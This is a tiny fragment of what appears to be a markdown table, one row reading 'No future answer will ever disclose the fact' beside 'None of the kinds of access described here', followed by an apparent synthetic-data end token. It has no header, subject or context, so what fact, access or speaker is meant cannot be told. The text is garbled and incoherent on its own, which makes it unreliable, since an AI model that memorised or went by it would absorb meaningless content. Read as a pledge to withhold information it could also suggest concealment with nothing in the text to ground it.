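| No future answer will ever disclose the fact | None of the kinds of access described here | – |
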